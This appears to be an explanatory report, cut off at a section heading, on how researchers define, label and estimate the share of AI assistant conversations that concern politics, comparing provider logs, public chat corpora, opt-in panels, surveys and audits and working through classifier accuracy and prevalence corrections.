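# What people ask AI systems about politics, and how it can be studied without exposing them

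## What is a political query, and who holds the records?

People ask AI chat programs, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, about politics and government. The companies behind these programs keep records of the conversations, and researchers have begun to use such records to learn what people want to know. Researchers' estimates of how much of this use is political differ by a factor of ten or more, largely because they define "political" differently.

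Which requests to an AI system count as political depends on the definition. For example, one person asks where a city council candidate stands on housing. Another pastes in the letter that ended her disability benefit and asks for help with an appeal. A third spends twenty minutes arguing to the assistant that his country lets in too many immigrants. Only the first request counts if "political" means elections and voting, but all three count if it means any dealing with public power.

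A political query is a user's message to an AI assistant that engages public power or government, though studies draw the exact boundary differently. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, uses a broad definition, counting a message as political if it "engages real-world public power or the business of governing". This includes elections, parties, policy, courts, war, immigration, taxes and welfare, as well as practical requests such as drafting a complaint to an agency or asking how a benefit works. It excludes office politics, role-play and fiction, and messages that merely contain a political word. Zu defines the term broadly because much of a citizen's contact with the state consists of forms, notices and eligibility rules, and an electoral definition misses nearly all of it.

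### What the definition does to the number

For *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), Anthropic analysed 250,000 conversations from a single week, using both a broad and a narrow definition of a political query. On its consumer app, 5.75% of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, which included following the news, researching policy, learning about candidates and navigating government services. Only 0.51%, about one-eleventh as many, concerned elections or voting.

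The ratio between the broad and narrow shares also changes over time. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10% of US conversations were political in the broad sense and more than 5% were about elections or voting. The broad share had not quite doubled since the earlier sample, while the narrow share had grown about tenfold, though these multiples are rough because they compare one day with a week's average. Estimates of how much an election changes what people ask therefore depend heavily on which share is measured.

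Two studies can also report the same figure while counting different things. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis by Free Systems, a newsletter on AI and democracy, puts politics at about half a percent of US Claude conversations in April and May 2026, close to Anthropic's 0.51%. The Free Systems figure comes from Anthropic's Economic Index, a public dataset that reports what share of conversations are primarily about each of many topics. The index lists taxes separately from "Politics and public record," so a question about what someone owes the state in taxes is not counted as political.

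A definition confined to public debate would exclude more than half of the political conversations in *State of the Prompt*, Rutgers University's study of ChatGPT conversations that Americans agreed to share. The study finds that 7.8% of the conversations involve politics, government or law. Of those, 53% concern the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation, and 43% concern society at large.

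There is a second choice to make, about units. Most studies count conversations, a conversation being one thread of messages between a user and an assistant. Prevalence is the share of conversations that are political under a given definition. Getting from messages to conversations takes a rule, and Zu's is that one political message from the user is enough:

prevalence = conversations with at least one political user message ÷ all conversations

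Under this rule, an entire forty-message thread about a kitchen extension counts as political if the user asks once how to get a building permit. That suits Zu, who wants to know whether politics enters a conversation at all, but it makes long conversations more likely to count. If threads were classified by main topic, this one would fall under home improvement.

The share also depends on whether we count conversations or people. In the Rutgers study, 7.8% of conversations were political, but 47% of people had at least one political conversation during the year. The study covers 3.4 million conversations by 65,689 adults, or about fifty each. If each person had held fifty conversations and about one in thirteen of them had been political, almost everyone would have had at least one political conversation. More than half had none, so either political use or use of ChatGPT overall must be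 concentrated in part of the group.

### What a conversation record contains

Mia Taylor, a voter in Los Angeles County, photographed her ballot in 2026 and asked Claude, "So, who do I vote for here?" Claude at first declined to answer, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. A record of such an exchange includes the photograph as well as the text. Because a ballot lists the contests for a particular set of districts, the photograph narrows down where the voter lives even if she never types an address.

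A record consists mainly of what the user and the AI system wrote. It also includes the date and time, a rough location that the company can infer from the user's internet address, and the account, with any name and subscription attached to it. Companies and researchers can derive further labels from the text. In the Economic Index, Anthropic labels conversations by subject, the kind of output Claude produced and the occupation associated with the request, alongside the date, hour, country and state.

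Memory features also let AI systems draw on earlier conversations. ChatGPT's memory adapts answers to what a user wrote before, including details that the user never asked it to keep. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), gives the example of a user who mentions their workplace in one conversation, which may affect the answer when they later ask whom to vote for. Even with memory switched off, the model often still has access to the user's full name, approximate location and data on past usage. A single political query may therefore look impersonal even though its answer was fitted to one person, and explaining that answer would require the rest of the account.

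### Five kinds of evidence

Provider logs are the conversation records held by the company that runs the assistant. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) draws on a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations classified by an automated pipeline at OpenAI, which nobody outside the company could have arranged alone. Logs show what people typed, at a scale no other source approaches, but they cover only one company's products and do not show what users did next, such as how they voted. A sample may also omit some types of account. When Anthropic let outside researchers study Claude usage in 2026, the conversations came from Free, Pro and Max accounts but not from Team, Enterprise or API customers (an API lets other software call the model directly), so a campaign office or a city agency on a business plan would not appear.

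Public corpora are released datasets of real conversations that anyone can read and count again. Zu combines the three best known, which come to about 4.30 million conversations after cleaning. WildChat contributes 3.18 million, collected from free public ChatGPT services whose users first consented to the collection and release of their conversations. It is the only one of the three with both timestamps and rough locations, which researchers need to study change around an event in a particular country. LMSYS-Chat contributes just under a million, collected in 2023 from a site where visitors compared models, and does not include locations. ShareChat contributes about 129,000 that users of five different assistants had made public through share links. None of the three is a random sample of AI users. WildChat leans toward people who went looking for free access, LMSYS-Chat toward people who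 like testing models, and ShareChat toward people who had a conversation they thought worth showing to somebody.

Opt-in panels are groups of people who agree to share their conversations with researchers. The Rutgers panel has 73,852 members in the United States, whose ChatGPT conversations cover July 2025 to June 2026. With a panel, researchers can connect conversations to a person's age or parenthood and follow the same person for months, which is mostly impossible with a public corpus. Even a small panel can provide a lot of data on each person. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people used their right under European data protection law to obtain their own histories and donated 825,000 interactions, an average of 2,750 each. Panels always leave out people who would never agree to join one, and those people may ask different things.

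Surveys reach people whether or not they use AI, cover all assistants at once, and can include questions about party and vote. But their results depend on how the questions are worded. In *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, Van Green (2026) reports for the Pew Research Center that 8% of US adults were using chatbots for that purpose. A survey by the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center, which CITP compares with a Pew figure of 8%, found 40% for election-related use. Looser wording can cover still more kinds of use. A March 2026 poll cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that 39% of Americans had used AI to understand politics "at least rarely". Free Systems adds that pollsters seldom ask about political use at all. Respondents also apply their own definition of politics, so the woman with the disability appeal could truthfully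 tell a pollster that she has never asked a chatbot about it.

In an audit, researchers put their own questions to an assistant and examine the answers. Fortune (2025) reported that during the 2024 US presidential campaign, a team at MIT sent 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost every day and collected more than 16 million responses. These responses are an excellent record of what the models would have told a voter who asked those questions, but they don't show whether any voter asked them.

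Most audits also go through the API, where the model has no account or history to draw on. Just before the 2026 midterms, CITP instead sent questions through the accounts of 160 ChatGPT users in five states, twice with memory on and twice with it off. With memory on, answers moved toward the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations. The analysis is preliminary and the shift is small, but an API audit could not have detected it.

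### How a prompt differs from a survey answer, a search and a post

A prompt, the message a user types to an assistant, resembles several older kinds of evidence about what the public thinks, so it is easily mistaken for one of them.

Survey respondents give opinions on questions a researcher has chosen, while people who prompt an AI system choose their own questions and usually don't state an opinion. Zu found an explicit stance in only 8.2% of WildChat's political conversations. Zu's coding instructions count praising or condemning fascism as a stance, but not asking what it is. Prompts are therefore good evidence of what people are trying to find out or get done, which surveys capture badly, but poor evidence of their opinions.

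A search query is the closest equivalent to a prompt, since it is also a private request for help. But a search is typically a few words long and returns pages written for everyone, while a prompt can include an agency's letter, the user's medical history and a request to write the reply, and the user can then ask follow-up questions. Prompts may also be becoming more personal. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, donors disclosed personal data more often and in greater variety over time. This is suggestive at best, because the 300 donors were volunteers and don't represent the public. The line between search and AI is blurring, since 65% of Americans say they at least sometimes come across AI summaries in their search results, according to a Pew figure that CITP cites. Chatbot logs and surveys about chatbots may miss those summaries.

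Unlike prompts, social media posts have an audience. People who post about immigration are partly telling others who they are, while people who ask an assistant about it generally have no one to impress. ShareChat offers a partial check because its conversations ended up in public. Of its political conversations, 27.8% contain a stance, over three times WildChat's rate. Zu attributes this to the conversations being public. The data fit that explanation, but people may just as well have chosen to share conversations that were already opinionated, and data collected after the sharing cannot separate the two explanations.

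"Private" here means only that other users do not see the exchange. The company has a copy.

### Who holds the records

Anthropic says data on real-world AI use is concentrated in "a handful of labs". It says outside researchers can rely on analyses that the companies publish, which reflect real usage but often address the company's own questions, or on public datasets, which they can study freely but which skew toward casual use. Anthropic has an obvious interest in how people see its data-sharing, but its description matches what outsiders can see of the five kinds of evidence. For instance, Free Systems found that Google's published report on Gemini use is too coarse to isolate particular political uses.

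Releasing the logs would not solve this, as the disability appeal shows. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether an agency's letters confuse the people who receive them. A useful record would include the letter, the county, the month, the claimant's circumstances and what she failed to understand, but a neighbour, an employer or the agency could recognise her from those details. Removing these details would make her safer but leave only a count of people who asked about benefits. The man arguing about immigration faces a different risk, because his record contains a political opinion, a kind of data that European law specially protects.

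Companies have so far handled the conflict mostly by keeping the conversations and releasing summary statistics. In Anthropic's 2026 pilot, teams from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation group METR designed their own studies of Claude usage, none of them about politics. They received only categories and the percentage of conversations in each, not the conversations themselves. This protected users, but Anthropic acknowledges that it also made it hard to notice when a badly worded question had put conversations into misleading categories.

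## How does a researcher decide which conversations are political?

Outsiders can check how a researcher labelled conversations only if they can see the conversations and the labelling instructions. Zu's study allows this because it uses the public corpora WildChat, LMSYS-Chat and ShareChat and includes its full prompts. It also reports the results of a test on 3,000 hand-coded messages in enough detail to show where the labels are wrong and why the standard correction for such errors fails here.

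### How the conversations became public

*WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) describes free chatbots that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Users did not need an account, but they had to confirm their consent twice before they could type anything. The service stored each exchange separately, so the researchers joined exchanges into conversations by matching chat histories, internet addresses and browser details. A wrong match changes the number of conversations, which affects any percentage of conversations later calculated from the WildChat data.

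The collection has since grown to 4.74 million conversations in its full release, *WildChat-4.8M-Full*, and an open version leaves out the toxic ones. Zu's count of 3.18 million suggests that Zu used the open version, which is probably missing some of the angriest political conversations. The loss may be small, since 88.5% of the toxic user messages that OpenAI's filter caught in the original WildChat were sexual.

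Zheng, Chiang and colleagues grouped a sample of conversations by subject for *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023) and found clusters full of nearly identical messages built on one template, probably submitted by scripts. Zu removes exact duplicates but would keep messages that differ by one word, so a single political template could be counted many times.

Yan, Nguyen and colleagues built the corpus in *ShareChat* (2025) by searching the Internet Archive for share links, so it includes a conversation only if the archive happened to save its link. The search produced 142,808 conversations. Zu has about 13,000 fewer, probably because Zu used a later release filtered by language. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) puts that release at 129,584 conversations, nearly three-quarters of them from ChatGPT.

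### From a message to a label

Zu labels only what users write, because the study is about what people ask for. If someone asks for a bread recipe and the assistant digresses into farm subsidies, the conversation does not count as political.

A small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1-nano, screens every message and flags any that might concern public affairs. The screen is meant to be permissive, since a false alarm gets a second look and a message set aside does not. (The prompt is less permissive than the aim: when unsure, the model is to keep its judgment "conservative" and mark the message for human review.)

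Two larger models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, then separately classify each flagged message using the same codebook, a set of written rules for assigning labels. Each model labels the message as political or not, assigns it one of twelve topics and one of eight purposes, and gives a confidence score. It can also mark the message for human review. The main results use GPT-4.1-mini's labels, and Claude's serve as a check.

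Many messages are instructions, such as a request to translate a court ruling, and a model might translate the ruling instead of classifying the request. Zu therefore puts each message between markers and tells the model to treat everything inside them as data.

Topic, purpose and ideology get separate labels because none of them can be inferred from the others. A message about housing benefit is about welfare whether the user wants the rules explained, needs an appeal drafted or thinks the benefit is too generous. Only the third user has taken a position. When a user takes a position, the models score it from −2 (left) to +2 (right) on an economic and a social scale, and rate its emotional intensity from 0 to 3. Messages that take no position get no ideology score.

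### One political message or one main topic?

Under Zu's rule, a conversation is political if the user sends at least one political message. The Economic Index figures that Free Systems used count each conversation only under its main topic.

In an invented conversation of ten messages, an accountant is moving from Ohio to Oregon, and her first six messages are about apartments, moving companies and what to pack. In the seventh and eighth, she asks how Oregon will tax her income if she keeps her Ohio job. In the ninth, she asks how to register to vote at her new address, and in the tenth, she asks for a farewell note to her colleagues.

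Three of the ten messages are political, so the conversation is political under Zu's rule. Its topic is taxation, the most common topic among the political messages, so the question about voter registration isn't included in the topic counts. Under a main-topic rule, the conversation is about moving house and isn't political.

The two rules can give very different estimates for the same corpus. If three conversations in a hundred are about politics throughout, six mention it but are mainly about something else, and the rest never mention it, prevalence is 9% under the one-message rule and 3% under the main-topic rule. The 9% figure better measures how often politics comes up when people use AI, while the 3% figure better measures how much AI use is mainly about politics.

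Some studies use a rule in between. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) used a model to read whole WildChat conversations from the United States and count those that "substantially" involved politics, leaving out passing mentions. The share was 3.5%, higher than Zu's 2.3% for North America despite the stricter rule. The two studies used different labelling models and different selections of conversations, which evidently had a larger effect than the rule. Researchers using Anthropic Insights, the company's internal analysis tool, can apply either rule because they write the questions that Anthropic's Claude answers about each conversation. Asking "Does the user mention politics?" would produce a very different number from asking "Is this conversation mainly about politics?"

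### How often the model and people agree

Zu compared the labels with human judgments on 3,000 messages, 1,000 from each corpus. People considered 1,287 of them political, and the model 1,543. They agreed on 1,188. Three measures follow from these counts:

- Precision is the share of the model's political labels that people confirm: 1,188 ÷ 1,543 = 0.77.
- Recall is the share of the truly political messages that the model finds: 1,188 ÷ 1,287 = 0.92.
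- Specificity is the share of non-political messages that the model correctly leaves out: 1,358 ÷ 1,713 = 0.79.

The model therefore errs mostly by including too much. Zu accepts this as the price of a broad definition that covers forms and benefits.

Agreement on the finer labels is lower. Where people and the model both considered a message political, they chose the same topic 61% of the time and the same purpose 64% of the time. Grouping related topics raises topic agreement to 73%, so many of the disagreements are between similar topics. A gap of a point or two between, say, policy and government services is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

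Zu also reports how consistently the two models label messages as political, using Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose each model labels 30% of messages political. If they labelled at random, they would agree on 58% of messages (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). If they actually agree on 91.6%, kappa is (0.916 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or 0.80. Zu found the same kappa across 552,732 messages, and researchers usually regard it as high. But kappa measures consistency, so it can be high even when both models make the same mistakes.

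People are not a perfect standard either, because results can depend heavily on who does the hand-coding. In *AraCrypto-ML* (2026), a study of Arabic Facebook posts about cryptocurrency, the corrected share of educational posts was 12.7% with one annotator as the standard and 24.0% with the other.

### Correcting the 3.9%

Across the three corpora, 3.9% of conversations received a political label. Some labels are wrong and some political conversations have none. The simplest correction multiplies by precision, to remove the false alarms, and divides by recall, to add back what the model missed:

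3.9% × 0.77 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 3.3%

Epidemiologists more often use the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which they developed for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Here recall goes by the name of sensitivity:

true prevalence = (observed prevalence + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With Zu's figures, this gives (0.039 + 0.793 − 1) ÷ (0.923 + 0.793 − 1), or about −0.235, which is impossible because the share of conversations that are political cannot be negative.

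The arithmetic is right, because the estimate turns negative whenever the observed share is smaller than the false-positive rate, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) explains. In the 3,000-message benchmark, the model wrongly labelled 21% of the non-political messages. At that rate, about a fifth of all messages in the corpora would be labelled political even if nobody mentioned politics. The observed share is smaller than that, so the real false-positive rate in the corpora must be far lower.

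The benchmark exaggerates it because Zu did not draw the messages at random. A random sample would have contained very few political messages, so Zu took set numbers from four groups:

| How the model had treated the message | Messages in benchmark | Model's final label: political | People's label: political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen set it aside | 810 | 0% | 1.1% |
| Second stage rejected it | 630 | 0% | 13.5% |
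| Second stage marked it for review | 300 | 94.3% | 19.3% |
| Second stage accepted it | 1,260 | 100% | 90.1% |

The 300 messages marked for review are a tenth of the benchmark but account for about 230 of its 355 false positives. Easy non-political messages, such as requests to fix code, dominate the real corpora but are scarce in the benchmark.

The same problem affects the 3.3%. Precision is about 0.90 among the accepted messages and 0.19 among those marked for review, so the overall 0.77 depends on how many of each Zu chose to include. Recall is probably overstated, because the screen's misses have little effect on the benchmark but could add up in a corpus where the screen sets aside nearly everything.

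A hypothetical mix shows how much this could matter. Suppose that out of every 1,000 messages, the screen sets aside 920, the second stage rejects 45 and the model labels 35 political. At the benchmark's rates, about 10 of the 920, 6 of the 45 and 27 of the 35 would really be political, for a total of 43. Recall would be 0.63, and the true share would be 4.3%, higher than the model's 3.5%, so the correction would raise the estimate. The 1.1% miss rate for messages the screen sets aside is based on only nine messages, so the real rate could easily be half or double that. The benchmark alone isn't enough to tell whether 3.9% is too high or too low, but Zu's replication files include accuracy figures reweighted to match the corpora, which are a better starting point.

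Even after reweighting, the benchmark measures accuracy on messages, while the 3.9% is a share of conversations. Under the one-message rule, a longer conversation has more chances to be falsely labeled political. If the model wrongly flags 0.5% of non-political messages, and the errors are independent, a non-political conversation has a 0.5% chance of being mislabeled if it has one message and about a 5% chance if it has eleven. Zu finds that longer conversations are political more often, and some of that increase could come from these accumulated errors. Recall improves, however, when a conversation has several political messages, because the model needs to catch only one.

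Researchers in other fields have dealt with both problems. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a study of British police logs, used a model to label short segments of text, combined these into whole incidents, and then corrected for error. The correction lowered the share of incidents with signs of mental ill health from 29.4% to 22.9%, and the share with signs of homelessness from 9.7% to 2.9%. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches crash reports for rare cases involving pregnancy, applies the Rogan–Gladen correction only to reports that passed a first screen. About 78% of those are genuine cases, so the formula works well. For Zu's corpora, the equivalent would be to hand-code a sample of whole conversations, correct the share among those that passed the screen, and estimate separately how many political conversations the screen missed.

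### Keywords, languages and the model's own politics

Zu tried a list of political words, which needs less computing than two language models and which anyone can inspect. The list covered elections, government, law, ideology, foreign affairs and civic action. It matched 6.9% of conversations but found only 47% of those the model had labelled political, and the model labelled only 27% of the matches political. Such a list can wrongly match a story about an imaginary president, and it can miss a message with no obviously political word, such as one in the benchmark from someone who could not transfer their social insurance online.

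The errors also differ between corpora. Politics is less than twice as common in ShareChat as in WildChat when measured by keywords, but nearly six times as common when measured by the model's labels. Zu therefore uses the keyword list only to audit the main results.

Classification is harder because 41% of the conversations are not in English. The models classify each message in its original language, and the codebook covers political activity that a list based on American politics would miss. One of its eight purposes includes applications for party membership and materials for "democratic life meetings", the Chinese Communist Party's sessions of criticism and self-criticism.

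How well this works in each language is less clear, because Zu reports errors by corpus rather than by language. Precision is 0.73 in WildChat, where nearly half the conversations are not in English, and 0.80 in ShareChat. LMSYS-Chat, the most English of the three, falls between them, so language can't fully explain the differences. Yan and colleagues tested their topic labels for ShareChat on only 100 messages, all in English, and reached 82% accuracy.

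A labelling model may be politically biased. It might label one side's concerns as everyday life and the other's as politics, or misplace the centre when it scores a user's position. Zu's main safeguard is the second model, which comes from a different company. The two models' economic scores correlate at 0.71, but the models could share a bias, and the published validation does not compare ideology scores with human judgments. Zu treats findings about movement to the left or right as secondary.

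The measured amount of political use can also depend on which model labels the conversations. Zu measured how much political use jumped as news organisations called the 2024 US presidential election. The jump was 3.72 percentage points with GPT-4.1-mini's labels, 0.24 with Claude's, and 4.20 when both models had to agree. Claude's total includes every conversation that both models called political, so the share that Claude alone called political must have fallen by almost four points at the same moment. That looks more like a quirk in the labelling than a change in what people asked. The rise in the share of political conversations where users took a stance varied much less, from 8.5 to 9.2 points depending on the labels used.

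## How much of what people ask AI is about politics?

Published estimates of the share of AI conversations that are about politics range from about 0.5% to 18.7%. The table gives the definition and counting rule for each estimate.

| Source | Period | Whose conversations | What counts as political | Counting rule | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free Systems, from Anthropic's Economic Index | April–May 2026 | US users of Claude | The topic "Politics and public record" | Main topic | About 0.5% |
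| Anthropic | One week, autumn 2026 | US users of Claude.ai | Elections or voting | Specifically about it | 0.51% |
| Anthropic | Same week | US users of Claude.ai | Politics, public policy or social issues | Touches on it | 5.75% |
| Rutgers University | July 2025–June 2026 | US adults who shared their ChatGPT conversations | Politics, government or law, including personal matters | Involves it | 7.8% |
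| Zu, WildChat | April 2023–July 2025 | Users of free public ChatGPT services worldwide | Public power or the business of governing | Any user message | 3.3% |
| Zu, LMSYS-Chat | April–August 2023 | Visitors to a model-comparison site | Same | Same | 3.9% |
| Zu, ShareChat | April 2023–October 2025 | People who made conversations public | Same | Same | 18.7% |

Political conversations make up 3.9% of Zu's three corpora combined, which happens to match the share in LMSYS-Chat alone. ShareChat raises the combined share because it holds only 3% of the conversations but about 14% of the political ones.

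In the Economic Index, politics ranked 66th of 189 topics, level with home furnishing. The largest topics, such as business operations and homework, each made up more than 3.5% of conversations. The rank isn't very informative, because it depends on how finely Anthropic divides the list. Politics is about as big as the average topic, which would have 0.53% of conversations if they were split evenly among all 189.

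### Why the estimates differ

The table gives two figures for the political share of Americans' Claude use in 2026, about 0.5% and 5.75%. Most of the gap probably comes from differences in how broadly politics is defined. The Economic Index has separate topics for taxes, geopolitics, news writing and news aggregation, so a question about a war may not count toward the 0.5%. Free Systems reports that taxes made up 0.34% of conversations in April, when Americans file their returns, and 0.14% in May. Counting taxes as political would raise the political share by roughly two-thirds in April but by little more than a quarter in May.

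The estimate also depends on the counting rule, and Rutgers's figures for health give some idea of how much. Health was the main subject of 10.2% of the panel's conversations, but a classifier that checked every conversation for health put the share at 22%, or about 18% without those about emotional support. If the pattern is the same for politics, which is a guess, the looser rule would not quite double the estimate.

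Some of the remaining difference may come from which products were included. The October figures cover only Claude.ai. For April and May, Anthropic (2026) combined ordinary chats with sessions in Cowork, its tool for longer office tasks, where people probably bring up politics less often.

Estimates for similar populations differ even when the definitions are all broad. The political share is 2.3% for WildChat's North American users, 5.75% for Americans on Claude.ai and 7.8% for the Rutgers panel. All three figures include practical dealings with government. The Rutgers figure also includes a person's own legal situation, so a divorce or a dispute with a landlord may count there but not under Zu's codebook. The users also differ, and it isn't possible to tell from these figures how much of the gap comes from the users and how much from the definitions.

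Zu's rule that one political message is enough makes conversation length important. In WildChat, politics appears in 2.6% of conversations with a single user message and 12.4% of those with eleven or more. Zu takes this as a sign that politics comes up when people work through a problem over many messages. But longer conversations also have more chances to include a political message, and the increase is smaller than chance alone would produce. If every message independently had a 2.6% chance of being political, at least 25% of conversations with eleven or more messages would contain one:

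1 − (1 − 0.026)^11 ≈ 0.25

Political messages evidently cluster in the same conversations, as would happen if people tend to stay on a subject once they raise it. The increase with length therefore only weakly supports Zu's reading.

Conversation length does not explain why ShareChat is so political. Even among its single-message conversations, 16.3% are political, a higher share than among WildChat's longest ones. Zu attributes this to people's choices about what to share, so the 18.7% figure is better evidence of what people choose to share than of what they ask.

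The estimates also depend on when the data was collected. Anthropic took its sample in the weeks before the midterms, and the broad share reached about 10% on Election Day, so 5.75% may be higher than the share in a month further from an election. Rutgers's 7.8% covers a full year without a national general election. It is probably the best figure for ordinary times, though only for one panel's use of one product.

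### What the largest providers have published

The estimates from provider logs in the table all come from Claude, but ChatGPT is the chatbot Americans use most. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, 44% used ChatGPT, about a quarter used Gemini, and about one in ten or fewer used Claude (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

Zu points out that OpenAI's large study of ChatGPT does not estimate political use. The study puts more than three-quarters of conversations under practical guidance, seeking information or writing, and a political query could fall under any of these. Google's report on Gemini is too coarse to give a political share, but according to Free Systems, it does show people getting help with tax filings and local licences. The available estimates for ChatGPT therefore depend on volunteers, conversations people shared, or free services that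 ran OpenAI's models.

As a rough comparison, Meta reported that political content made up about 6% of what US Facebook users saw in their feeds in 2020, and less than 3% in a later analysis. Zu's figures for WildChat and LMSYS-Chat are in the same range, though Zu defines politics more broadly. Elections and voting make up only 4.8% of WildChat's political conversations, or about 0.16% of all its conversations.

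Free Systems argues that even a small share can matter on a service this large, as critics of Facebook did when its executives cited the 6%. OpenAI reported 18 billion ChatGPT messages a week in July 2025, so each percentage point would be 180 million messages a week. These counts don't measure how much the messages affect the people who send them.

### Regions and political systems

In WildChat, Zu found politics in 5.8% of conversations from Sub-Saharan Africa, 4.7% from Latin America and the Caribbean, 4.0% from Eastern Europe and Central Asia, and 2.3% from North America. The share varies less by political system or internet openness. It is 3.1% in democratic or free countries and 4.0% in authoritarian or unfree ones, and 2.9% where the internet is open and 3.9% where it is closed.

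One possible explanation, according to Zu, is that people turn to AI for political information that is scarce, expensive, censored or distrusted where they live. The regional data support this only slightly, since information requests make up nearly 70% of political messages from Sub-Saharan Africa, compared with 65% across all three corpora. Local events probably contribute too. War and diplomacy are more prominent in conversations from Eastern Europe and Central Asia, which fits the conflicts in that region.

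The pattern could also come from who uses the service. Suppose 30 people in each of two countries ask a political question. In one country AI is an everyday tool, and users send another 1,270 requests about homework, code and recipes. In the other, few people use the service and send only 490 other requests. Politics then makes up 2.3% of requests in the first country, as in North America, and 5.8% in the second, as in Sub-Saharan Africa, even though the same number of people asked about it.

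Early users in places where AI is less common may also be unusually interested in politics, good with technology, or keen for an outside source of information. Zu therefore treats the regional shares as a description of WildChat's users and warns against ranking countries by political interest. Figures for individual countries are even less reliable, because some countries with high shares contribute few conversations.

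### From conversations to people

Members of the Rutgers panel averaged about 52 conversations each. If everyone had held exactly 52, and each had independently had a 7.8% chance of being political, the share of people with at least one political conversation would have been:

1 − (1 − 0.078)^52 ≈ 0.985

Only 47% of people actually had one. That is roughly what we would expect if everyone had held just eight conversations.

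Differences in how much people use AI could produce this result by themselves. Suppose 80% of people had five conversations each and the other 20% had 240 each. The average would still be 52. If every conversation had the same 7.8% chance of being political, practically all the heavy users would have at least one political conversation, but only a third of the light users would. Overall, 47% of people would have at least one.

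Uneven interest in politics could also produce this result. If everyone had 52 conversations but 53% of people never raised politics, the other 47% would have to raise it in about one conversation in six to bring the overall share of political conversations to 7.8%.

Rutgers's health figures suggest that uneven use explains a lot. Health was the panel's largest subject, and nearly everyone has some reason to ask about it during a year. Yet only 49% of people had a conversation with health as the main or a secondary subject. It seems more likely that many panel members rarely used ChatGPT than that half had no questions about health. Americans' use of chatbots in general is also very uneven. Gottfried and colleagues found that 4% of adults used them almost constantly and another 12% several times a day, while about a quarter used them several times a week or less and about half never did.

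Interest in politics surely varies as well. Looking only at panel members with at least fifty conversations would help separate the two explanations. Nearly all of these people would have had a political conversation if uneven use were the only explanation, but about half would still not have had one if uneven interest were the only explanation.

About 31,000 people had about 265,000 political conversations over the year, an average of between eight and nine each. Heavy users raise that average, so the typical person of the 31,000 probably had fewer.

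### What people tell pollsters

Surveys include people who never use AI, but their estimates depend on the questions asked and on how often someone must use AI for politics to be counted. For *Few Americans use large language models to get political information*, the polling firm Verasight asked 1,000 US adults in September 2025 how often they used large language models, such as ChatGPT, to inform themselves about politics. Of these, 53% said never. The other 47% included the 14% of all respondents who did so less than once a month and the 24% who did so at least weekly.

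The share of people who get news from chatbots also depends on how often they must do so to be counted. In Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, 9% of adults said they got news from chatbots often or sometimes. Including those who did so rarely raises the figure to 25%.

Verasight asked about politics again in March 2026, but changed the question. The new one, reported in *Views on AI in elections* (2026), began "When using AI chatbots to inform yourself about politics" and asked respondents for their reasons. One of the answers was that they never used chatbots for this, and 56% chose it, compared with 53% in the earlier poll. The difference is small enough to be sampling error, so the two polls don't show that political use fell.

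Survey questions about elections cover a narrower subject, but some measure only current use of AI while others include plans to use it. Pew's 8% for election information covers current use only. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a May poll of 1,892 registered voters in which 15% said they were very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, reports that 21% of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. Questions that include plans should generally give higher figures, because some people who plan to ask a chatbot about the candidates will not do so.

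CITP cites a figure of 40% for election-related use of AI, from the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center. This figure is harder to explain because only about half of adults use chatbots. If "AI" meant only chatbots, about four in five chatbot users would have had to consult one about an election.

Search engines may explain part of the difference. Six in ten adults in Gottfried and colleagues' survey said they read the AI summaries that appear above search results, and someone who read one about a candidate could reasonably say they had used AI. In the May poll of registered voters, 62% expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates, four times the share who expected to use a chatbot.

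Seeking political information from chatbots also looks much more common as a share of chatbot users than as a share of the whole population. The AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* reports on a British government survey of 2,499 UK adults around the 2024 general election, in which 32% of chatbot users had sought information directly relevant to their vote. This was equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, because about six in ten did not use chatbots.

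Age differences in political use may largely reflect who uses chatbots at all. In Verasight's March 2026 poll, 53% of adults aged 30 to 49 used chatbots to inform themselves about politics, compared with 35% of those 65 and older. The gap in overall use is at least as wide, with Gottfried and colleagues finding that 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, compared with 28% of those 50 and older. The age groups don't match exactly, but the figures don't show that younger chatbot users are especially likely to ask about politics.

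The Rutgers panel provides a rough check on the surveys. If 44% of US adults use ChatGPT and 47% of those users have a political conversation with it in a year, about 21% of adults have one. Verasight's estimates are more than twice as high, even though Rutgers also counts questions about people's own taxes and benefits, which few would describe as informing themselves about politics. Including other chatbots would close some of the gap, and the Rutgers volunteers may differ from other ChatGPT users. Some survey respondents may also be counting search summaries or overestimating how often they ask AI about politics.

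## What do people want when they ask about politics?

A political query has a subject, such as taxes or a war, and a purpose, such as understanding a rule or getting a letter written. Elections are usually a small share of political queries, although according to Anthropic they made up about half of US political conversations with Claude on Election Day 2026. Statistics about purpose are easier to misread than those about subject, because one request can reasonably count as a search for facts, a writing task or a request for advice.

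### Policy and paperwork

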